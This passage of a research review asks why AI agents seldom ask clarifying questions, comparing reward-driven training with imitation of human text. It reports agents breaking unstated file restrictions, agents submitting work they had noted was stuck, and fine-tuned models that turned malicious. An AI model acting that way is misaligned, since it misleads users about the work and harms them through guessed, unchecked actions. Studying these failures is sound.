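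Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions and 12.5% of runs when the goal was missing. The researchers then recalculated the second figure from the same runs, replacing the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Success rose to 36.6%, so about two thirds of the higher score came from questions that the ordinary score had treated as unfinished work. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a reply would supply everything missing and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. When the goal was ambiguous instead of missing, the recalculation added only 6.6 points.

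The tasks with missing constraints show how a score can reward not asking. These versions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits. Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a restriction. Huang and colleagues checked for violations separately, so they recorded a success rate of zero. A benchmark that checked only the finished work would have counted those runs as successes. It would be harsh to blame the agents for breaking unstated rules, but asking before opening sensitive files was the one reliable way to learn them, and a completion score gives agents no reason to ask.

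Asking improves an agent's results when a benchmark includes someone who answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to remove important details, and had GPT-4o play a user who knew the full version. Agents that had to consult this user solved up to 74% more issues than agents that couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the complete issues, while its average run grew from 65 steps to 75. The ten extra steps roughly measure $c$ for the agent, but not for the user, and the simulated user was probably more patient than most real ones. It could also tell the agent which files to edit, which many real users couldn't.

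### What agents do when asking is clearly the better choice

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask questions when the arithmetic favours asking. Its 300 programming and database tasks each lack three to five necessary details, and each detail has so many possible values that a lucky guess is very unlikely. The researchers kept a task only if models that couldn't ask solved it at most 5% of the time. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated human, who gave the missing detail if the question was on target. In the worked example's terms, $p$ was close to 0, so almost any question on target was worth asking.

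The agents still asked too little or about the wrong things. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% with all the details supplied and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, and its questions uncovered only 22.7% of the missing details. The agents weren't working out which action would score best in their situation.

The incentive explanation holds that training strengthened guessing where it was rewarded, and that the habit then carried over to places where it isn't. This fits the finding that, among the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, 45% were cases in which the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Submitting is the right choice in a training environment where only submitted work can score. But students do the same in the last minute of an exam, so an agent could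 also have learned it from people. Some failures had a simpler cause, because the GPT models often showed no sign of having noticed that anything was missing.

Not every setup produces this reluctance. *LHAW* (2026) also removes details from long tasks and gives agents a tool for asking a simulated user. In one of its tests, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of runs, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts was 32 percentage points higher when it had access to the user. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, models and prompts, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered. But if models had a habit of guessing that carried over to every setting, it would have appeared in both.

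### When the score trains the model

A leaderboard can use the same formula as a training reward, but it affects a model only indirectly, if developers respond to it. OpenAI acknowledges this in its account of hallucination, saying that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucination but motivate developers to build models that guess. Counting binary benchmarks can't prove that developers respond this way.

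Rewards in reinforcement learning change how the model behaves. For programming agents, the reward often copies the benchmark's scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training loop that does this with about 280 SWE-bench tasks. The agent runs commands in a container with no network connection until it submits. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) likewise uses only the final outcome, scored 0 or 1, to train a model to edit code.

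Companies use this kind of reward on their main models too. *SWE-Universe* (2026) turns large numbers of real programming problems into training environments, uses the pass-or-fail result as the reward, and reports applying the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a flagship model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Programming agents are now trained with the same pass-or-fail rule that leaderboards use to score them, so the incentive explanation no longer has to rest on guesses about developers' motives.

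*Li²SAO* (2026) discards training attempts that fail for technical reasons, such as a container that won't start, so that the model isn't penalized for them. An attempt that ends in a question would still count, because it produces a valid record. With no working code, it would score 0, the same as a broken repair.

Common training algorithms can turn that zero into a penalty, because they compare each attempt's score with the average for its batch. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the customer-records task, for a user who wanted the records archived. Five attempts archive them and score 1, two delete them and score 0, and one asks and scores 0. The average is 0.625, so each archiving attempt counts as +0.375, while the question and the deletions each count as −0.625. The algorithm therefore discourages asking the user as strongly as deleting records the user wanted to keep. If a different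 user wanted deletion, the two deletions would score 1 and the average would be 0.25. The algorithm would then favor deleting, but it would still discourage asking, because the question's score of 0 would again be below average.

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if the model has some other response that escapes the penalty. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines a typical reward of this kind, with +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. There is no third category, so a question counts as incorrect and gets −1, while archiving the records gets $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. Training on mathematics can be equally strict about form. In *MulFeRL* (2026), a response without a final answer in the required format gets zero, so a question would get zero too.

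When tests reflect what the user wanted, an agent that confidently solves the wrong problem fails them and earns no reward, so Trinh and colleagues' complaint that current training doesn't penalize this isn't quite right in those cases. But asking earns no reward either. Preference training often fails to reward asking too, because raters usually score a single turn.

The choice of training tasks may add to the effect. Kimi-Dev initially drops any task that the model fails in all 16 attempts, and SWE-Universe removes tasks that are too hard or too easy. Dropping tasks that always fail makes sense because if every attempt scores 0, none stands out from the average and the model learns nothing. But the model would also fail every attempt at a task that lacks a detail nobody could guess, so the filter would remove that task too. The remaining underspecified tasks would be those in which guessing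 sometimes works.

None of this proves that test-based rewards make models stop asking, but the most suggestive case is Qwen3-Coder, another Alibaba model. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that its developers trained it by running its code in 20,000 environments in parallel. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it shortened issues, it never asked anything, even when the researchers told it in the prompt that questions were critical to success. When they required it to consult the user, it asked about six questions per issue, more than any other model they tested, but often ignored the answers. For example, it searched the code for a file whose location the user had just given.

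That is how a model might behave if it had learned a fixed routine for SWE-bench tasks, and the researchers suggest that training should stop prioritizing task completion alone. But Claude Sonnet 4, which performs about as well on SWE-bench, asked questions about 56% of the shortened issues and 8% of the complete ones when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. A model can evidently score well on a benchmark that has no user and still ask questions when there is one. The companies have published too little about their rewards to show why the models behaved differently.

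Even a reward that favoured questions would have a limited effect, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already tries. In Su and Cardie's test, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of ambiguous questions. A model that asked at that rate in training, with 16 attempts per task, would ask at least once on only about 5% of tasks. On the other 95%, the algorithm would have no question to reward, even with a simulated user ready to answer. How often a model asks before reinforcement learning begins depends on the text it learned to imitate.

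## How could human text teach a model to avoid questions?

Human text could teach a model to guess if people often leave their questions unasked and their writing reflects this. Psychologists and management researchers have spent decades studying the reluctance to ask. It is harder to establish whether this reluctance shows in text, since the internet is full of people asking questions.

### Why people hide that they don't know

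Goffman introduced his idea of face in 1955. As Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß summarise it in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), people protect their face by softening what they say or, in extreme cases, by not saying it.

In 1987 the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed face into a theory of politeness. They distinguished positive face, the wish for other people's approval, from negative face, the wish to get on with things unhindered. A clarifying question can threaten both. It takes up the listener's time, which intrudes on their negative face, and it can expose the speaker as ignorant of something they should know, which damages the speaker's own positive face. Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of such an act as a sum:

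$$W = D + P + R$$

$D$ is the social distance between speaker and listener, $P$ is the listener's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. As $W$ rises, speakers become more indirect, and eventually they keep quiet. The terms have no units, so the formula can only rank situations. A new employee told to "clean up the old customer records" should find it easier to ask a colleague at the next desk what "old" means than the head of the company.

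Management researchers reached a similar idea in 1983, when Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings suggested that employees who want feedback weigh its value against the damage that asking might do to their image. In *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, Miller and Jablin (1991) looked at new employees, who have the most to learn while their colleagues are still forming a first impression of them. A later experiment, *An experimental study of newcomers’ information seeking behaviors during organizational entry*, found that newcomers use five tactics: they ask openly, ask a third party, hint, watch others, or test, which means doing something to see how people react. Their choice depended partly on the social risk of seeking the information. An AI agent does something close to testing when it picks one interpretation of a request and waits for the user to object.

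Newcomers do ask about some things, though. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. Throughout the six months, they got technical information mainly by asking someone, usually a supervisor, and other kinds mainly by watching. A model that copied these accountants would often ask whether "clean up" means delete or archive, since that looks like technical information.

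In *Seeking Help in Times of Need*, the psychologist Fiona Lee explains why people can be so reluctant to ask for help at work. The asker admits to not knowing something, becomes dependent on someone else, and concedes that the helper knows more. Lee gives the example of the Hubble space telescope's mirror. Its manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, brought back a retired optical designer, Roderic Scott, to advise the team, but the technicians avoided him and turned up the radio when he knocked on the door of the polishing room. As tests revealed worse and worse flaws, the lead engineer restricted access to the records. The telescope went into space with a defective mirror, although the company had plenty of experts who could have caught the error.

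Lee also reports that leaders and other high-status people ask for help less than their subordinates do. Brown and Levinson's formula would suggest the opposite, because a subordinate has little power over a leader. But leaders have more standing to lose. An AI assistant is in both positions, because it takes orders from a user who expects it to know almost everything. *Verbal strategies for seeking help in organizations* (Lee, 1999) applied politeness theory to how people word requests for help, and predicted that power, gender and social norms would all affect the wording.

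How embarrassing a question is to ask also depends on who is to blame for the missing information. In *Help seeking, self-esteem, and achievement motivation*, 48 female undergraduates believed they were doing badly at a task and could consult guidelines that might help. They sought help significantly more often when they could reasonably blame their failure on something other than themselves. This is a problem for the face-saving version of the imitation explanation. A user who types "clean up the old customer records" has left out a detail, so asking for it needn't embarrass anyone else. A model with human face-saving habits should ask that question more readily than one that reveals a gap in its own knowledge.

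### What askers fear and what others think

Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression* describes experiments, published in 2015, in which Alison Wood Brooks, Francesca Gino and Maurice Schweitzer tested whether people fear that asking for advice makes them look incompetent, and whether that fear is accurate. In one, 199 students answered seven questions from an IQ test. Half earned a dollar for each correct answer, and the other half earned a dollar for each point a partner gave them on a seven-point scale of competence. Before starting, each student could send the partner a request for advice, a neutral greeting or nothing. Among students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those paid for looking competent.

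The gap probably overstates the fear. The first group could earn more by using advice to raise their scores, while the second group earned nothing directly from a correct answer. Some of the second group may not have asked simply because they had no use for the advice. The experiment also makes it harder to separate the two explanations for models' behaviour, because the researchers changed how often people asked by changing what they paid people for. People may save face because they have been rewarded for it, and a model trained on their writing could pick up the habit without ever receiving those rewards.

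In a second experiment, 170 students did a brain teaser and then received a message from a computer program posing as a partner who was about to try it. Students who got a request for advice rated the partner as more competent than students who got only a friendly greeting. But people thought less of someone who asked them about a subject they knew nothing about, and asking about a very easy task neither helped nor hurt. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Deciding to Seek Advice Signal Weakness?* likewise notes that the benefit is clearest when the problem is difficult. Brooks and her colleagues attribute the benefit to flattery, since a request for advice implies that the adviser's opinion is worth having. A clarifying question such as "Which records do you mean?" doesn't flatter the person in this way.

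These results call for caution because of concerns about Gino's research. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes a review that a group of her co-authors set up in response. On the resulting website, Many Co-Authors, all 143 of her co-authors were invited to say where the data for each study came from. Other researchers have found similar effects. In a simulated performance review by Katie Liljenquist and Adam Galinsky, also described by Scientific American, people playing bosses thought better of a junior manager who responded to harsh criticism by asking for advice. Qiu, Du and Lu's *Not Bowing Down Thine Ear* reports five studies in which people underestimated how good an impression they would make by asking someone less competent than themselves for help.

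Some people are right to fear that asking for help will make them look less competent. *Are male leaders penalized for seeking help?* (Rosette, Mueller and Lebel, 2015) found in a workplace study that male leaders seemed less competent when they sought help, but female leaders did not. Its experiments traced the penalty to people's idea that a typical leader supplies answers, rather than to an impression of weakness. If that generalises, people lose face when they act out of role, so a question could damage a supposed expert's image even if a trainee could ask it safely.

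*Seeking Advice in the Workplace* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, describes a stable aversion to seeking advice, commonly caused by the desire to look competent to colleagues, bosses and subordinates. Employees who expect to look foolish may be wrong, but that hardly matters for a model that learns from text, because the questions they don't ask are missing from the written record either way.

### How unasked questions disappear from text

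According to the frequency version of the imitation explanation, models rarely ask questions because the text they learn from rarely includes the questions people asked while producing it. Someone writing an encyclopedia article or a printer manual may ask colleagues dozens of questions, but the finished text contains only the answers.

Forums lose questions in another way, because people who don't know the answer seldom post. Suppose 100 people read a forum question that leaves out an important detail. Ninety move on without replying, eight assume something and answer, and two ask for the detail. Only 8% of the readers guessed, but 80% of the replies are guesses:

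$$\frac{8}{8+2} = 0.8$$

This thread contains nothing from the other ninety readers, who didn't reply. A model trained on it would learn that people usually answer such a question, when most people don't.

The layout of a website can keep clarifying questions out of training data. Stack Exchange, a large network of question-and-answer sites, tells users to put requests for clarification in comments, not in answers. The person with the problem often then edits the question to add what was missing. A training set that keeps only the question and the accepted answer will then contain a complete request followed by a direct solution, with no sign that anyone asked for clarification.

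How a base model behaves as an assistant also depends on the examples in its prompt. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which researchers got a base model to act as an assistant by showing it fourteen conversations where the Assistant was helpful. If the Assistant never asks a question in such examples, the most natural continuation is a fifteenth conversation without questions. Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect on a much larger scale.

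### How a character could carry the habit

In the face-saving explanation, the model also learns what kind of person is speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest predicting what it will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would give that response to that request. According to their persona selection model, training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character, even in unrelated situations.

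One way to make this precise is to treat each example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model starts out equally unsure whether the Assistant is a careful colleague, who asks about 70% of unclear requests and acts on the other 30%, or a bluffer, who acts on 95% of them. Then it trains on an example in which the Assistant acts on an unclear request without asking. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is a bluffer rises to

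$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

After three such examples, the probability that the Assistant is the bluffer is 97%. The model would then guess in other settings too, because that is what the bluffer would do. If each request had included the words "just use your judgement", both characters would have acted without asking, and the examples would have been weak evidence of which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues think the claim that all fine-tuning is this kind of updating is somewhat too strong, since post-training also seems to add things that were not in the base model.

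The calculation leaves out a third kind of person, who acts at once because they know what the user wants. An employee who has worked with the customer database for ten years may know that "clean up" always means archive. In writing, this employee looks the same as the bluffer. A model that learns to write like the employee but lacks their experience will guess as confidently as a bluffer, even though nobody in its training text was hiding anything.

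### What the persona evidence supports

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from training that had unexpectedly broad effects. A model trained to use archaic bird names began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people, but this did not happen when the requests openly asked for insecure code. These results make sense if training changes the model's idea of who is speaking, since someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions.

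Measurements inside models also support this. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of internal activity, and turning it up or down strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. This direction already exists in the base models, before any post-training.

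Models also show human traits that developers are unlikely to have rewarded, so human text is the most likely source. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did.

A scoring rule can't explain why a model would claim to be wearing a blazer, so that behavior suggests the influence of human text. The same argument doesn't work for skipping questions, because a scoring rule can produce a habit of guessing. The persona selection model makes it plausible that an Assistant could inherit a fear of looking incompetent, but none of its evidence concerns clarifying questions.

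Lachenmaier and colleagues come closer to testing face-saving. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models about the positions of German political parties, phrasing each question once so the right answer was yes and once so it was no. GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when it had to agree and 63.6% when it had to disagree. Mistral 7B scored 80.1% and 43.1%, while Llama 3 8B showed almost no difference. The researchers then asked questions based on a false claim, such as whether voters resented a party for a view it did not hold. GPT-4o rejected the false claim in only 38.1% of its responses. Even when it had answered every direct question about a fact correctly, it rejected the false claim all three times in only about 53% of cases.

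The researchers see a partial match with human face-saving, because people also avoid contradicting each other. But a model that says yes too often for any reason would show the same difference on the direct questions, and post-training might have taught these models to agree. Any face-saving would also have protected the user's face rather than the model's own.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. At the extremes, the underlying model might have no goals and only simulate the Assistant, or it might have its own goals and use the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose this mechanism learned to switch to a confident expert whenever a request was unclear, because experts scored well. The resulting behaviour would look like a character trait, even though the switch to that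 character was learned from reward.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that the finished model does more than predict text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task Claude likes and one it dislikes, and had the model write how the coin landed. In one version, it chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave both sides about equal chances. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make models less like the characters in their text, although they did not notice this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also warn that the features researchers can interpret may tend to be those inherited from pretraining, which would make the persona selection model look better supported than it is.

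The characters a model inherits from its training text include AI assistants as well as people. Internal features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model talks to a user, and text about earlier AI assistants seems to shape how newer ones behave. If rewards taught earlier assistants to guess, and their conversations then ended up on the web, a new base model could learn the habit from them. It would then be imitating behaviour that came from other models' incentives rather than from human embarrassment. This possibility makes guessing in a recent base model weaker evidence of human influence than the same behaviour in a model from 2020.

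### Who asks and who answers

Developers train the Assistant to act as a helper, so the relevant pattern in human text is how often *helpers* ask something before they help. A model that copied the overall rate of questions in human writing would ask constantly, since forums consist largely of people asking for help with their own problems.

How often helpers ask questions differs a lot between settings. A technical support agent usually has to ask several questions before offering a solution, while someone replying on a forum often answers in a single post. The conversations in which helpers ask the most also tend to be private or spoken, so they are probably rarer in training text than in life. Morrison's accountants, for example, got their technical information by asking questions in a supervisor's office, and nobody publishes those conversations.

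*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* counts the clarifying questions in 100 conversations between pairs of people playing a building game in Minecraft. The architect can see the target structure but can't build. The builder, who is the helper here, can't see the target and has to follow the architect's typed instructions. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions. The study reports this as 3.1% of utterances, but its own total of 3,343 utterances would make it 5.4%. The reported percentage may be based on smaller units of speech.

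Both figures sound low, yet 77% of the conversations contain at least one clarifying question. There is no contradiction, because a conversation has about 33 utterances. If each had an independent 5.4% chance of being a clarifying question, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.054)^{33} \approx 0.84$$

A model that copied these players perfectly would ask something during most jobs, but if researchers graded only a single reply, it would appear to almost never ask.

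### Human builders and model builders

The same study then gave models the conversations up to certain points and compared their replies with what the person had done at those points. To find the points, the researchers combined two existing sets of annotations. One marks clarifying questions and confirmation questions, such as "like that?", and what they were about. The other marks ambiguous references, which are words or phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "that" or "the red end". There were 24 ambiguous references to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the game world.

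Only one of the people's 24 references to the conversation was even loosely related to a later clarifying question, and none of their 16 references to the game world prompted an immediate question about its meaning. Often they had no need to ask. When an architect writes "that's perfect", for example, the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" covers.

In other cases guessing led to extra work. One architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one". The builder picked the wrong block and had to redo the work. A model at the same point asked which of two blocks the architect meant. Another builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", started building and later had to make extensive changes. There, a model asked whether to mirror the blocks across a particular plane.

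The people did ask when an instruction left out something they needed for the task, such as the colour of a block or which way a row should run. They also interrupted to ask whether a pattern was about to repeat, and often built something first and then typed "like that?" to invite a correction. The models did neither. The study concludes that people mostly ask about the task and rarely about references, while models ask about references more than people do and about the task less.

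| Builder | Questions at all marked points | Relevant questions at the 16 ambiguous references to the game world |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 400, because of how the points were chosen | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, shown a worked example | 327 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

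If models simply reproduced human conversation, they should have let "the red end" pass without a question, as the human builders did, and they should sometimes have typed "like that?". They did neither, which is evidence against simple copying, at least from this kind of conversation. It is also evidence against a simple face-saving account, because the models asked questions in the same places where people kept quiet.

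The half of the reversal that concerns the task is much less secure. The researchers found about 400 of the 440 marked points by looking for places where a person had asked something, so the human rate at those points is 100% by definition and no model could exceed it. The totals in the table also combine all kinds of marked point and include irrelevant questions. In the study's printed examples, the models asked about colour and orientation much as the people did.

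In the other half, the prompt told the models acting as builders that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, so their behavior can't show how often they would ask by default. The human builders could see the game, whereas the models received only a list of coordinates, which may have made phrases like "the red end" harder to resolve. A difference between zero and five is also weak evidence, because there were only 16 such references and one person judged whether each question was relevant.

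One comparison supports the frequency version. The researchers gave Llama 2 a worked example in which a builder notices three blue blocks and asks which one the architect means. With this example, the model's relevant questions rose from none to three, and its total questions rose from 276 to 327. The researchers credit reasoning, because asking models to think step by step also helped a little. But the example contained both the reasoning and the question, so the model may simply have copied the builder's behavior of asking. Testing an example with the same reasoning but no question would distinguish between these explanations.

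People's habit of building first and checking afterwards suits Minecraft, where anyone can remove a misplaced block. An agent that learned this habit from Minecraft conversations would delete old customer records before asking whether it should. To test whether models learn such habits from text, researchers would need to remove the instruction to ask questions and include base models, because every model in this comparison had already gone through post-training.

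## How does question-asking change between pretraining and the finished model?

If copying human text is enough to stop models from asking, base models should already avoid clarifying questions. If rewards are the cause, base models should ask about as often as people do, and asking should fall during post-training. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, so researchers can run the same test on each copy and see when the model starts asking less.

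A fall during post-training doesn't automatically point to rewards, because supervised fine-tuning is also a kind of copying:

| Where asking becomes rare | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| Already in the base model | The model copies its pretraining text |
| During supervised fine-tuning | The model copies example responses that rarely contain questions |
| During preference optimization or reinforcement learning | Questions score below answers |

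A base model that rarely asks clarifying questions may be imitating people accurately, since these questions made up only a few percent of messages even in the Minecraft conversations. A fair test therefore compares the model with people at the same point in the same conversation.

### Putting models in a human helper's place

Shaikh and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. They drew 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. Whenever the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. Each of the model's messages can therefore be compared with the one the human wrote at that point. GPT-4 then sorted all the messages by type.

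They counted clarifying questions separately from follow-up questions, which assume the meaning is understood and ask for more information. Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps tell the two apart. "O.K. Are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. "O.K. Do you mean your family or people in general?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarifying question.

| Conversations | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 | Follow-ups, people | Follow-ups, GPT-3.5 |
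|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Charity appeals | 0.28% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

People asked clarifying questions in only about one turn in 33 when giving emotional support, and almost never when asking for donations. GPT-3.5 asked them far less often than people did in both settings. But in the English lessons it asked follow-up questions nearly as often as the teachers did, so it didn't avoid questions in general.

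OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-3.5, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a model themselves. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to Mistral 7B, a small open model, using UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate model to predict raters' preferences. They saved ten checkpoints in each stage and repeated the emotional-support test on each.

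Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which compares *when* the model and the person asked:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the model and the person agree about whether to ask, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A model that asked at the human rate but at random moments would score about 0, and one that matched the person every time would score 1, or 100 on Shaikh and colleagues' scale. Two human counsellors who independently continued the same conversations scored 48 for clarifying questions, although there were only four such questions.

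This agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but declined during DPO. The correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-ups, where −1 would be a perfectly steady fall. This is the best-known evidence that preference optimization damages a model's sense of when to ask. But the ten checkpoints all came from one training run, so they aren't independent. The researchers also started DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest agreement. Part of its lead may have been luck, in which case later checkpoints would be likely to score lower even if DPO had no effect.

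The rates complicate the story further:

| Mistral 7B, emotional support | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 20.0% ± 3.1 | 16.0% ± 2.7 |
| Clarifying questions | 0.47% ± 0.5 | 0.93% ± 0.8 |
| Agreement with people on clarifying (κ × 100) | 12.4 ± 16.1 | 9.8 ± 12.7 |

Follow-ups became rarer and clarifying questions became more common, but the rise in clarifying questions is unreliable because the counts are so small. The conversations had 22 messages each, about half of them from the supporter, so clarifying questions rose from about five to about ten in roughly 1,000 supporter turns. The fall in agreement at the end of training is also unreliable, since it is much smaller than its margin of error. Preference optimization may have made this model's timing worse, but it did not measurably reduce how often the model asked clarifying questions.

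The Mistral results don't show how the model came to clarify so rarely. Its rate was already a sixth of the human one after supervised fine-tuning, and the published results don't include the base model's rate. They would also miss a sudden drop early in fine-tuning if it came before the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through. Such a drop is plausible because ChatGPT wrote the conversations in UltraChat, and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, never clarified in these emotional-support tests. A model that learned the habit from those conversations would have been imitating another model rather than people.

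### A base model that clarified as often as people

Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback, and this time they included the base model. Some models were trained with DPO and others with PPO, which optimizes for preferences using reinforcement learning.

| Emotional support | Clarifying questions | Agreement on clarifying (κ × 100) | Follow-up questions |
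|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | 48.5 | 27.9% |
| Llama 7B base | 3.01% | 14.5 | 15.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.24% | 14.4 | 15.2% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 2.11% | 5.2 | 11.2% |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 2.58% | 6.5 | 12.1% |

When the base model imitated human supporters, it asked clarifying questions almost exactly as often as they did. This is some evidence against the idea that copying human text is enough to stop a model from asking questions. However, the test was favourable because the prompt included a human supporter's earlier messages, which showed the model how to behave. A base model that has to continue from "clean up the old customer records" has no such examples to follow.

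Agreement with people hardly changed during supervised fine-tuning and fell by more than half during either kind of preference training, as the incentive explanation predicts. Follow-ups also fell mainly during preference training. Clarifying questions, however, fell most during supervised fine-tuning, by about eight per 1,000 turns, and the PPO model asked more of them than the model that had only been fine-tuned. Shaikh and colleagues report that PPO reduced the rate of these conversational checks by 7.0% on average, but that average combines falls in follow-ups and acknowledgements with a 15% rise in clarifying questions. All of these differences in clarifying questions are small enough to be due to chance.

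Even the DPO version of Llama asked for clarification in 2.1% of turns, far closer to the human rate than to GPT-3.5's. So the experiment reproduces the worsening in timing, but not how rarely OpenAI's models ask for clarification. Llama's rate may have held up better than Mistral's because its training data, unlike UltraChat, came largely from people. But the two runs also started from different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

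### What happened on Reddit

In *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, Jung, Mun and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of three newer model families. They collected 3,564 posts and 38,205 comments from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions and had each model reply to the posts. They chose half the posts because several people had replied with questions, so the human comments contain more questions than a random sample would. OpenAI's o3 then sorted every question by its purpose in the conversation.

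| Model family | Requests for information or confirmation | Rhetorical questions | Suggestions, offers and requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | More in the base model | No significant difference | More in the base model |
| Qwen-3 30B | More in the base model | More in the tuned model | More in the tuned model |
| Llama-4 Maverick | More in the tuned model | More in the tuned model | More in the tuned model |

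Two of the three model families asked fewer information-seeking questions after post-training, but the third, Llama-4, asked more, so post-training does not always reduce question-asking. Companies post-train their models differently, and the incentive explanation predicts a drop only where the training rewards answers over questions.

The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because of how Jung and colleagues counted questions. When a reply contained several questions, they divided its weight equally among them, so a request for information counted as 1 on its own but only ½ if the model also asked a rhetorical question. Tuned Qwen asked more rhetorical questions, which could lower its score for information requests even if it made just as many. OLMo-2's use of rhetorical questions did not change significantly, so its fall in information requests is more likely to be real.

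OLMo-2's base model also asked more questions than the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. At least part of the drop therefore happened before preference optimization, while the model was learning to copy example responses. In Shaikh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, preference training worsened the timing of questions. Different models could therefore end up with the same behaviour because of different stages of training.

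Few of these questions resemble the one that would save the customer records. Models' requests for information often came at the end of a long answer, such as "Would you like to know more about...?" or "What do you think?", while people's were short and stood alone, often just "why?". A closing offer to continue doesn't settle what the user meant, so Llama-4 could have started making many more such offers after post-training without becoming more likely to ask for clarification. Most posts on the forum are also complete questions, which leave a model little to clarify.

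Jung and colleagues then told the models to write as Reddit users, in casual language, without sounding like a chatbot. If the assistant persona were the only thing keeping a finished model from asking human-like questions, this instruction should have made its questions more human-like. They measured how far each model's mix of question types was from the human mix, with 0 meaning identical. Four of the six models moved further away, with GPT-4o going from 0.298 to 0.412 and Llama-4 from 0.231 to 0.270. OLMo-2 moved closer, from 0.383 to 0.318.

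In character, the models relied too heavily on rhetorical questions and questions seeking agreement, such as "Who wouldn't want to be able to do that?". They copied the tone of a forum but not the way its members get information. Giving the models a list of question types worked far better for OLMo-2 and DeepSeek-R1, although it made GPT-4o and Llama-4 less like people. These results are evidence against the idea that giving a model a human character also gives it human questioning habits. They are weaker evidence about embarrassment, because an anonymous commenter on a forum for "stupid" questions risks little of it.

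### Abstention rises in some stages and falls in others

More recent work has used open checkpoints to track abstention and confidence through training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, says it can't tell, or adds a suitable caveat, so its score is an upper limit on how often it asks.

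They tested Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe, on two sizes of Llama 3.1. Its last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The figures are average shares of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained:

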